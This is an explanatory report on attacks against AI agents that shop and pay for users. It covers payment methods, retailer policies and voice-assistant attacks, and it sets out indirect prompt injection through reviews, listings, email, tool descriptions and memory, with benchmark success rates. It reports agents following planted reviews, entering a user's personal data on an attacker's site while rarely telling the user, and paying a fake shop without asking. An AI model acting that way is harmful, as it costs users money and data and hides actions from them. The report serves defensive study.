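# Adversarial attacks on AI assistants that place orders and make payments

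## What happens when an AI assistant buys something for you?

An AI assistant, which companies often call an agent, is a language-model system that acts for its user through tools such as a browser, a shop's ordering interface or a digital wallet. It can recommend a pair of shoes, as a chatbot can, but it can also put them in a cart and pay for them. An order or payment that an assistant prepares or completes for its user is a delegated transaction. Several large technology companies released such assistants in the autumn of 2026.

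Delegating purchases to an AI assistant creates a security problem because the assistant has to read web pages, reviews and product listings written by strangers, some of whom may be trying to mislead it. If a chatbot is misled, the user can still ignore its wrong answer, but an assistant with access to a card may pay the wrong business before anyone checks.

### How a language model uses tools

A language model takes in text, and in many current systems images and sound, and produces more text. It cannot open a web page or charge a card on its own, so its developer connects it to ordinary software and gives it a list of tools with a short description of each. One tool fetches a page, another clicks a button, and another requests a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives details such as which page to fetch. The software carries out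 the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads the longer input and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished.

The model only writes requests, so the software around it can refuse them, for instance by rejecting any payment above a set amount. The weak point is how the model interprets what it reads. It receives the user's instructions, the developer's rules and a stranger's product review as one run of text, and it can misjudge which parts are instructions to follow and which are only information.

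An adversarial input is text, sound or an image designed to make an AI system do something its user did not ask for. When an attacker places one in material that the assistant reads while working, such as a web page, a review or a product listing, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text that a model works from, and the injection is indirect because the attacker never talks to the assistant.

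### One pair of shoes in six steps

When a user asks an assistant to buy, for example, running shoes in their size for under $120, the purchase goes through instruction, search, cart, authorisation, settlement, and delivery or return.

At the instruction stage, the assistant reads the user's request and whatever it has stored about them, perhaps a shoe size and an address. The only other party involved is the company that runs the assistant. The request leaves a lot open, such as whether $120 includes tax and delivery and whether a second-hand pair would do. The assistant can ask the user or guess.

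The search involves more outsiders than any other step: search engines, marketplaces, manufacturers, sellers, advertisers and reviewers. The assistant reads their pages to decide which shoe suits the request and which shop to buy it from. Most of the text on these pages comes from people with something to sell, and the user sees little of it.

Next, the assistant fills the cart. It reads the options on the shop's page and picks a size, a colour, a delivery speed and, on a marketplace, one of several sellers offering the same shoe. The choice of seller can determine the payee, the person or business that receives the payment. Suppose the shoes cost $109, delivery $8 and sales tax $9. The total is $126, and the assistant has to decide whether the order is still what the user asked for.

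Authorisation covers two separate permissions, one from the user for the purchase and one from the user's bank for the charge. In a human-present purchase, the user approves the final cart and the payment before money moves. In a human-not-present purchase, the assistant completes the order alone, within limits the user approved earlier. In both cases, the assistant reads the checkout page and submits the order. The shop then sends the payment details through a payment processor and a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account, the amount and the payee, but it generally cannot tell whether the user wanted the item. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that a merchant's fraud filters may still block an agent's payment.

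Settlement is the movement of money from the user's bank to the shop's bank, often a day or more after the purchase. The assistant makes no decisions at this step and at most reads a receipt. Once the money has moved, a mistaken payment has to be reversed because it is too late to stop it.

Then the shop packs the shoes and a carrier delivers them. The assistant may read the tracking messages and, if the shoes don't fit, decide with the user whether to ask for a return. The user usually still deals with the shop. OpenAI's payment service leaves fulfilment, returns and customer service to the business that made the sale, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). If the shop refuses a refund, the cardholder can dispute the payment with their bank. If the dispute succeeds, the bank reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback.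 In mid-2026, it was far from settled how these arrangements apply to an assistant's mistakes. Melissa Bridgeford, whose company Wizard Commerce makes shopping agents, acknowledges in Kahn's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) that the industry had no agreement on how to handle fraud, refunds and returns.

### Ways of paying

The assistant can pay for the shoes in at least five ways, which differ in what the assistant handles, who approves the particular purchase, and what the user can do afterwards.

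| Way of paying | What the assistant handles | Who approves this purchase | If the payment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card details typed into a web form | The real card number | The user, or nobody, depending on the assistant | Refund or chargeback, but a dishonest site now has a number it can use again |
| Payment token | A substitute for the card number | The user, or nobody, depending on the assistant | Refund or chargeback; the real number stays private |
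| Wallet with approval for each purchase | Usually a token | The user, every time | Refund or chargeback |
| Authority given in advance | Usually a token, plus the user's limits | Nobody; the earlier limits stand in | Refund or chargeback, with room to argue over what the user allowed |
| Cryptocurrency | A key or account that can send funds | The user, or nobody, depending on the set-up | No chargeback; recovery usually depends on the payee |

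The rows overlap. A token is a kind of credential, and approval and advance authority are ways of deciding when the assistant may use a credential, so a single product can combine them.

Typing into a web form works wherever a person can shop, and most agent orders still go through pages built for people. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of live figures from a company that sells fraud prevention to merchants, shows that 20% of agent orders in the week of 23 November 2026 checked out through a commerce protocol, a shared format in which an assistant and a shop exchange order details directly. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) likewise puts the share that used shops' existing pages at more than 80%. Not all of these orders expose a real card number. The token that ChatGPT Wallet supplies has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so it fits an ordinary checkout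 form.

An issuer can restrict a token to one merchant, one amount or one period. A token good for $120 at one shoe shop is worth very little to a thief. But these limits don't stop the assistant from choosing bad shoes at that shop, and a token without a merchant restriction also works at a fraudulent shop.

Some assistants ask the user to approve each purchase just before payment. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, asks for a fingerprint or face scan. Users can also give permission in advance. A user might allow up to $120 on running shoes this month and not hear about the purchase until the shoes arrive. Some payment schemes store such permission in a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user, or an assistant acting within the user's limits, has authorised.

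Companies expect customers to move gradually from approving each purchase to authorizing purchases in advance. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, that people would approve most purchases themselves at first. Forestell suggested that the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" after a thousand approvals.

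Cryptocurrency payments don't involve a card issuer. The assistant signs a transfer with a cryptographic key, and a shared network records it. This suits software that buys small services from other software, since neither side needs a card account. But a confirmed transfer is usually final, and there is no bank to decline a suspicious payment or reverse it.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

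On 29 September 2025, Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out 'instant' purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025) reported OpenAI's first attempt at purchases inside ChatGPT. A month later, PayPal agreed to add its wallet to ChatGPT, with its buyer and seller protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2025).

OpenAI's Instant Checkout feature lasted about half a year. It was prone to errors, and merchants disliked its 4% fee on each sale. Ortutay and Sweet report that OpenAI retired it in March 2026. Bridgeford, cited in Kahn, says the change of course also led early retail partners, including Walmart, to pull out.

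On 10 June 2026 Visa announced that it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT. Instant Checkout had covered only select merchants, but the new arrangement could in principle reach any merchant that accepts Visa. Users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. Axios adds that the companies did not yet know what users would see, so the agreement is best understood as infrastructure. That same week Matt Maher, who runs the technology research firm M7 Innovations, told the panel that Kahn covered that a customer still could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. He blamed security protocols, missing standards and retailers' blocks.

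The consumer products followed in the autumn. Meta launched its assistant Muse in September, only in the United States and Canada, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by late October, according to an analysis cited in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). OpenAI launched its always-on agents, Dots, in the same month. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which makes online purchases with the user's approval, on 21 October.

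OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but the wallet opened only to adults in the United States with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and an eligible American card. OpenAI expects users eventually "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, product categories or time periods, according to a statement quoted in Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

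### Which shops let assistants in

A working wallet is no use at a shop that turns the assistant away, and in 2026 American retailers took very different positions.

Walmart chose to admit outside assistants under its own controls. *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (Walmart, 2026) announced Agent Profiles, an Agent Gateway and new terms for AI agents. A profile registers the assistant within the customer's account and lists its purchases separately from the customer's own. The customer can approve every order or set a cap of $50, $100 or $200, and the agent never sees the card details, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). With our $120 shoes, the $100 cap would block even the cheapest pair, at $109, and the $200 cap would leave about $80 to spare. The Gateway gives assistants their own route into the shop. Walmart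 says the ordinary website is slow for automated programs and they make errors on it, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

Other companies have set different limits on agents. Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company would admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November, including on access through travel agencies.

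Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, blocks outside shopping agents and promotes its own, including Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, a start-up whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated demands to stop. Perplexity called the suit baseless and said Amazon objected because agents don't look at the ads it shows shoppers. InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026) describes the two rulings that followed. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon, finding strong evidence that they violated the federal computer-fraud law. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth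 Circuit reversed that order, in the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may lawfully access online platforms.

The appeals court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site through the agent, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The court therefore found Amazon unlikely to win its computer-hacking claim, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

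The August ruling on a preliminary injunction decides only what happens while the case continues, so Rijo's conclusion that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar seems too strong. The ruling also did not require Amazon to open its site. In September, Amazon blocked Muse and showed users a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate its conditions of use.

### How many purchases assistants make

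Far more people ask an AI what to buy than let one buy it. More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to choose what to buy (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to American retail sites rose 91% in a year, though many of those visits end without a sale or with a person at the checkout. In October, PYMNTS estimated that about 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI. It also found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website, which blocks outside agents.

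Two estimates put the share of online orders completed by AI assistants in late November 2026 at well under 1%, but they differ by a factor of about 25. Manic reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday, or 0.016%. Huxiu reports that they accounted for 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. The two sources almost certainly cover different shops or define an agent order differently. Huxiu's figures also fit badly with Forter's finding that the average agent order was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase. If agent orders are more than twice as large, their share of value should be about double their share of orders, but in Huxiu's figures it is half.

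Growth from that low base has been very fast. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders on its network during Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season, and 16 times as many as in early September. These multiples are a poor guide to the size of the market. Huxiu observes that new products and wider monitoring inflate them, and a starting figure close to zero does too. Forter also has a commercial interest in agent purchases because it is one of OpenAI's fraud-prevention partners for ChatGPT Wallet.

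Much of the growth comes from Muse, which is less than three months old and accounted for 47% of the agent orders on Forter's network over 90 days and 53% in the latest week. People also seem to let agents make larger purchases than one might expect. The average agent order was $509 for travel, $250 for physical goods and $119 for restaurants and food. Most shoppers still complete checkout themselves, plausibly because, as Huxiu argues, it already takes only a few minutes. Comparing computers or flights and hotels takes longer, and shoppers can get the AI's advice on that without letting it pay.

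## How can a false command reach the assistant?

People could shop by voice years before language models could fill an online shopping cart. Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, takes orders and charges them to the owner's account. Researchers therefore had several years to study what happens when a device that can spend money receives a command from the wrong source.

### Commands by voice

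In January 2017, a six-year-old in Dallas asked her family's Echo to play doll's house with her and get her one. A doll's house arrived the next morning. When a San Diego breakfast programme covered the story, presenter Jim Patton repeated the child's request on air, including the word "Alexa". Viewers then complained that their Echos had been activated and had tried to order doll's houses, according to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*.

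There is little evidence that the broadcast caused any purchases. The station received a handful of reports, and Patton did not think any device had completed a purchase, according to a Verge report archived in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017). The fact-checking site Snopes found no confirmed order from the broadcast, and neither of the two Alexa devices it tested would order anything without first displaying the item and its price and asking for spoken confirmation. Amazon also said that users have to confirm a voice purchase with a "yes". The incident involved no attacker, but Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo’s Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, identifies a real weakness: Amazon had turned on voice purchasing by default on a device that could not tell one speaker from another.

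Later that year, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent spoken commands as ultrasound, which people cannot hear. A microphone's circuits slightly distort the signal, which recreates the original voice inside the device. The commands worked on nearly all of the 16 devices in the study, at distances between 2 and 175 cm (165 cm for the Amazon Echo). Background noise made the attack much less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised one full command every time in an office but only 30% of the time on a street. The researchers placed calls and opened web pages, but they did not test a purchase. A later detector, which relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound, caught 99% of inaudible commands, according to the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023).

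Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, hid the command inside a recording that people could hear. They tested this on DeepSpeech, an open-source program that turns speech into text, and picked ten wrong transcriptions for each of 100 recordings. For each transcription, a computer searched for a very quiet change to the recording that would make DeepSpeech produce exactly that text, and it found one every time. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

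The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, because Carlini and Wagner knew everything about the recogniser's inner workings and fed it the altered files directly instead of playing them aloud. Their test involved no assistant or purchase. A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues published *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). They acknowledged that people could easily hear the changes in earlier recordings of this kind and that the recordings failed when played through the air. Their own changes were effectively inaudible, and they made progress on getting the recordings to work through the air, but only in simulated rooms.

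The first of these studies to include a purchase command used light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) showed that microphones respond to a flickering laser beam as if it were sound, a finding they made public in November 2019. Their commands reached some smart speakers from 110 metres away, and in one test the beam travelled 75 metres from a bell tower through a closed double-glazed window. One of the four test commands was to order a product. The range tests counted a success when the device recognised all the words, whether or not an order followed. A Google Home Mini recognised the purchase command nine times out of ten at 20 metres, but never at 25 metres. The attacker needs a clear view of the device and a steady aim.

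*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that an Echo would obey commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker could play them by pairing a phone or computer with the Echo from nearby, or by getting the owner to open a malicious skill (an Alexa app). The researchers attempted five real purchases on their own account and completed all five, although the Echo misheard one command and ordered a different product. Alexa asked for confirmation but accepted a recorded "yes". Amazon had pointed to this confirmation step as a safeguard in 2017, but it guards against accidents much better than against attackers because it doesn't check who is speaking.

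The attack had practical limits. People in the same room always heard the commands, and Amazon emails the owner about each order, so the owner has time to cancel. Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity. In March 2022 it told Threatpost that it had fixed the problem of skills staying open through long silences, and that it monitored skills for malicious behaviour. It did not mention the pairing route in that statement.

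### Amazon's purchase code and voice recognition

Owners can require a four-digit spoken code for every order, as Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains. The code would have stopped the television presenter. Guessing it is impractical. Sugawara and colleagues report that Alexa sends the user to the phone app after three wrong attempts, and three guesses at a random four-digit code have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of succeeding. But the owner has to say the code aloud, so an eavesdropper can learn it. Esposito and colleagues also point out that a malicious skill posing as Alexa could ask for it.

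Voice recognition is harder to assess. Sugawara and colleagues found that Alexa refused purchases from voices it did not recognise, but recognition was off by default on smart speakers. Phones and tablets checked the user's voice by default, but only for the wake word, the phrase that activates the assistant. On all four phones and tablets in the study, an off-the-shelf synthetic voice passed as the owner's. Two years later, Esposito and colleagues stated that Alexa did not use its voice training to lock any actions. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, unless they meant security locks in general rather than purchasing.

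Amazon now lets owners restrict purchases to recognised voices, but the restriction does not cover payments through Amazon Pay or digital goods such as Kindle books, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Owners who never shop by voice can avoid the problem by turning off voice purchasing with a few taps in the app, according to Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*.

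### Why language models have a related weakness

The Echo of 2017 accepted any voice that reached its microphone. A language model has a similar problem with text because it reads the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

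Older technologies had the same flaw, and engineers fixed it by separating commands from data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Attackers also typed database commands into forms meant for names and addresses. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that a database can now receive its instructions separately from the customer's entry, which prevents the software from running the entry as a command.

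Language models in common use have no equivalent. Developers do label parts of the text, for example as the user's request or the contents of a web page. These labels are useful but do not create a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why the labels don't work better. The researchers used probes, which measure a model's internal state, to find out whom the model treats as the source of each passage. The models relied more on how a passage sounded than on its label, so text on a web page that resembled a user's request produced much the same internal state as a real request. The stronger this confusion was, the more likely the attack was to succeed, and the researchers could predict the outcome before the model wrote anything.

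There is also a mathematical argument that the problem cannot be completely solved in today's designs. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible when a model converts instructions and data into points in the same mathematical space and nothing in its design enforces a separation between them. A different design might avoid this limit, and *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes one attempt. Its researchers trained two versions of each of two small models, with about 4 and 7 billion parameters. One version received everything in a single stream, while the other kept the developer's rules, the user's input and the model's answer in separate streams. Fewer injections succeeded against the separated versions on nearly every benchmark. This is encouraging, but some injections still succeeded, and the models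 behind commercial assistants are probably much larger than the ones tested.

An assistant that ignored every instruction it found on a page would shop poorly, because shop pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as to choose a size before adding shoes to the cart. One shopping example in *AlignSentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, is a harmless search result that advises checking product pages for discount codes. A detector that treated every instruction as an attack would flag this result.

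The NCSC's guidance describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy holds powers that the attacker lacks, and the attacker tries to get the deputy to use them. For example, a stranger who cannot charge the user's card could write a product review that tricks the assistant into charging it.

### Where the assistant reads strangers' words

An attacker can plant an injection anywhere they can put text the assistant will read, and a shopping assistant reads from many places.

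**Web pages** are the most open of these, since anyone can publish one. A page can also contain text that people cannot see but software can read. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had manipulated the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser with a few words hidden in a shared document or a copied link.

**Product listings** are pages too, but the seller controls what they contain and the marketplace gives them some credibility. The assistant has to read the title, description and specifications to do its job. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) studies instructions planted by a provider whose offers the agent is considering. It follows the simulated conversation past the recommendation to the point where the user decides whether to authorise the action. This step matters because a biased recommendation does no financial harm until someone acts on it.

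**Reviews** let outsiders write on a shop's page, so an honest shop can deliver an attack without knowing it. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use real websites, includes a scenario in which one planted review among genuine ones recommends a specific rival product. The attack counts as successful only if the agent buys that product.

**Images** can contain text that the assistant reads along with the rest of the page, or changes too slight for people to see. Qin and colleagues note that such changes make image-recognition systems mislabel what they are shown, even in the physical world. Those systems sort pictures into categories, so the results don't establish how a shopping assistant would respond to an altered product photo.

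**Email** can carry a false command because anyone who knows an address can write to it, and shops and carriers use it to send receipts, delivery notices and requests for payment. The risk depends partly on what the user asks for. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises against telling an agent to review the inbox and take whatever action is needed. An assistant given such a broad request has little basis for rejecting an action suggested in an email as outside its job.

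Attackers can also use **tool descriptions**, the short texts a model reads to choose a tool. Outside companies may write both a tool and its description. An attacker who controls the description can try to make the assistant choose the attacker's price-comparison service over an honest one. If this works, the attacker controls everything the service returns to the assistant.

**Stored memory** lets an attack outlast the visit that caused it. If an assistant saves notes on its user's sizes and preferred shops, text on one page may lead it to save a false note. Weeks later, the assistant will treat that note as something it knows about the user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* reports that earlier research has shown attacks on both tool selection and stored memory.

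**Messages from other assistants** will become more common as shops use agents of their own. Unlike most web pages, a seller's agent can adapt its message to each reply. It can also influence the assistant without an injection. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that in simulated bargaining, seller agents told to open with a high price (anchoring) obtained higher final prices.

### What an attack can change

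For delegated transactions, it is more useful to sort attacks by the part of the purchase they change than by the channel they use, because attacks through the same channel can cause different harms. A planted review, for example, could affect which shoes the assistant buys or which shop it pays.

| What changes | In the shoe purchase | Who is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of product | The assistant buys the attacker's $118 pair although the $109 pair suits the user better. | A seller or brand |
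| Cart or price | The assistant picks the right pair but adds a paid warranty that the user did not want. | The shop, or a seller on it |
| Payee or address | The assistant pays a copy of the real shop, or has the shoes sent to a stranger. | A thief |
| Credential | The assistant types in the real card number where it should have used a payment token. | Anyone who can use the number again |
| Memory | The assistant saves a false note that the user prefers a certain shop, and goes there for the next pair. | Whoever planted the note |

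A change of payee can cost the user the whole payment, while a change of product may cost only a few dollars. But a change of product is easier to miss, because a user who asked for running shoes still receives running shoes. *Who Pays the Price?* accounts for this by scoring the attacker's success separately from whether the agent failed at its task. An agent that buys the attacker's chosen product may still have completed its task with a suitable product, so a test that measured only completed purchases would miss the attack.

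Memory is different because changing it doesn't itself move money, but the change can later lead the assistant to buy the wrong product or pay the wrong payee. The cause is also hard to trace, because a user who investigates the bad purchase may find nothing suspicious on any page the assistant read that day.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

So far, most attacks on language models have used text that instructs the assistant to do something. An attacker can also give the assistant false information instead. Suppose the user wants good shoes for under $120, and a page falsely reports that the manufacturer has recalled the $109 pair. An assistant that relies on this report will rule out that pair and buy the $118 one. It will still be following the user's request, because recalled shoes would have been a bad choice.

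False facts are harder to recognise than false commands because they look like ordinary content. An instruction to change the payee is out of place in any shoe review, but a review might reasonably mention a recall, a size that runs small or a shop's new web address, and a false statement about these can read just like a true one. To tell them apart, the assistant needs information about the shoes or the shop from a source other than the page.

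This also limits what better separation of instructions and data could achieve. The NCSC lists three kinds of defence under study: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise real instructions, and marking which text is data. A false recall notice is data, so it would be correctly marked, and the assistant would be right to treat it as information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes a mature solution as one in which a model can learn from untrusted content without that content altering its goals or permissions. The false notice alters neither, so it could pass through even that system and still determine what the assistant buys.

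Unlike an instruction, a false fact is something the assistant can check. It could look for the recall on the manufacturer's site or with a safety regulator. But checking takes time, and for many claims, such as how many pairs are in stock, the seller is the only source. The attacker also has to make the harmful action look like a sensible way to carry out the user's request. This is fairly easy when the attacker wants to sell a different shoe and probably harder when the attacker wants the card number, though people do give out their card numbers in fake "security checks".

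OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that, in its experience, the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple commands to override the assistant's instructions. Social engineering is the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Such a story can use a false fact to justify an instruction that would otherwise look suspicious.

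### Where advertising ends

Sellers have always tried to influence shoppers, mostly without injections or lies. A shoe company may pay for a good position in search results, show its best reviews first and call its shoes comfortable. An assistant that ignored all of this would miss useful information, since a high rating often reflects a good shoe.

But assistants can be very responsive to such cues. ABxLab, a test system described in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, varied prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive phrases for several language-model agents, and found large and predictable shifts in what they chose. *A Cue's Hidden Price* itself measures the effect in money, by varying the price of a product that carries a cue until the agent is equally likely to choose that product or its rival. If a badge on the $109 shoes influenced the agent as much as a $6 discount, for example, the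 badge would be worth $6 to the seller. According to the paper, such a figure holds only for a particular prompt and should not be read as the agent's willingness to pay in an economic sense. Still, a seller who could measure it could use it to choose the most effective badge.

Ordinary advertising differs from an attack because it is supposed to be true and doesn't claim the user's authority the way a planted instruction does. So an honest badge is advertising, a false badge is a planted fact, and text that poses as a message from the user is an injection.

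Real cases can be harder to classify. Advertisements are often phrased as commands, and while a person knows that a banner urging them to buy today has no authority over them, an assistant may treat it as an instruction. A seller might also try to influence assistants without the user's knowledge by writing true statements that only assistants can see. The pressure may also come from the company that runs the assistant rather than from an outsider. According to earlier work cited in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, assistants with promotional goals can influence which products people choose.

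The user's request is often too vague to settle whether an input is adversarial. An adversarial input makes an assistant do something its user did not ask for, but the user in our example asked only for running shoes in the right size for under $120. If a truthful badge leads the assistant to buy a $112 pair instead of the $109 pair, the purchase still meets every condition the user set, so the badge is hard to call an attack. It is also hard to call ordinary advertising if the seller chose it because, in tests, it overrode the assistant's comparison of quality and price.

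## How often do these attacks succeed in tests?

In tests, the success rate of attacks on shopping assistants has ranged from almost zero to nearly 100%. Some of this variation comes from differences between the assistants, but much of it comes from differences between the tests.

### How a test is built

A test needs a task, a planted input, a goal for the attacker and a rule for deciding whether the attacker reached it. In the running-shoe example, the task would be to buy a pair in the user's size for under $120. The researchers set up an imitation shop, so nobody loses money, and plant a review on one of its pages. The attacker's goal might be for the assistant to buy the $118 pair. Because a language model can respond differently to the same page, the researchers run the assistant many times. If it buys the $118 pair in 30 of 100 runs, the attack success rate is 30%.

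A careful test also includes runs without the planted review. If the assistant buys the $118 pair in 30 of 100 runs with the review and 10 of 100 without it, the review raises the purchase rate by only about 20 percentage points.

The imitation shop should react to what the agent does. AgentDojo, an early benchmark of this kind published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, includes a simulated bank. When an agent makes a transfer, the simulated account changes, so researchers can check whether money moved instead of relying on the model's description of what it did.

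Small differences in how a test defines success can change the measured success rate. *Who Pays the Price?*, the benchmark that scores the attacker's success separately from the user's task, includes a case where the user wants one item and the attacker wants the agent to order it three times. Only three separate orders count as a success. If the agent places two orders, or one order for three units, the benchmark records that the agent departed from its task but that the attack failed, though the distinction would probably not matter to the user.

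The failure rate also depends on which attacks are tested. In its system card for GPT-5.2, the document that reports tests of the new model, OpenAI measures resistance to known injection attacks, which is little evidence of how the model would handle new ones. In a separate test of harmful requests, OpenAI removed examples that all its models had handled safely, because the scores would otherwise have been too close to perfect to be useful. Removing easy examples raises the failure rate even though the model hasn't changed. This gives companies that sell protection a reason to pick hard examples, while developers have a reason to be content with easy ones.

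Tests also differ in how many attempts the attacker gets, what software surrounds the model and whether any filters are switched on. Suppose the success rate is 2% after 15 attempts in a browser in one test, and 12% after one attempt in an imitation shop in another. The second assistant is not necessarily six times as easy to deceive, since the tasks, attacks and goals all differ. Rates are most useful for comparisons within a single test, where researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

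### Success rates against shopping agents

*Who Pays the Price?* provides the most detailed figures on shopping. Its researchers wrote 22 types of attack and adapted each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran each case three times on each of four combinations of browser agent and model, for 3,168 runs in total. In the indirect attacks, the attacker could change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as reviews, ratings and product details. In the direct attacks, the attacker altered the user's own request. Strangers can rarely do this, and the researchers included the direct attacks only for comparison.

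| Browser agent | Model | Success of indirect attacks | Success of direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 42% | 79% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 86% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 53% | 92% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 77% |

Knowing which model an assistant uses does little to predict how often attacks succeed in these tests. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate of indirect attacks by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. Someone choosing a shopping assistant would therefore need test results for the whole product.

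Attacks that targeted the user, for example by causing an unwanted purchase or exposing personal details, succeeded in about half of the runs. These attacks disrupted the user's task in fewer than one in five runs, so a user who checked only whether the order had gone through would often not notice them.

The figures are approximate because GPT-5 itself judged the runs. Human reviewers checked half of them and agreed with GPT-5 91% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. Both models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

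Kankaala's *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?* reports a lower rate. Kankaala, who leads threat intelligence at the security company F-Secure, built a shopping agent and an imitation marketplace, then planted a review saying that a discount code was available on an outside website. In 12 of 100 runs, the agent visited that site and entered the user's name, date of birth and Social Security number. It almost never told the user.

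The 12% success rate comes from 100 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 20%. Kankaala deliberately made the agent easy to deceive by using Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from Anthropic, and giving it vague instructions, on the assumption that companies would do the same to save money. That assumption may prove right, but the test covered only one prototype built on it, and the attacker wanted personal data, not a payment.

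In *Scamlexity*, Guardio, a company that sells protection against scams, describes a test of Perplexity's commercial browser, Comet. Guardio's researchers opened a fake Walmart shop and told the browser's agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, the agent filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user.

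Guardio's test shows that Comet could pay a fake shop, but not how often it would, because Guardio gives no counts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the browser stopped only occasionally, but Guardio's own account doesn't say which outcome was most common. The test also began with the fake shop already open, which assumes that a person had already fallen for the scam. Still, the attacker didn't need to plant any instructions for the agent. The agent had a clear task, which didn't include checking whose shop it was using.

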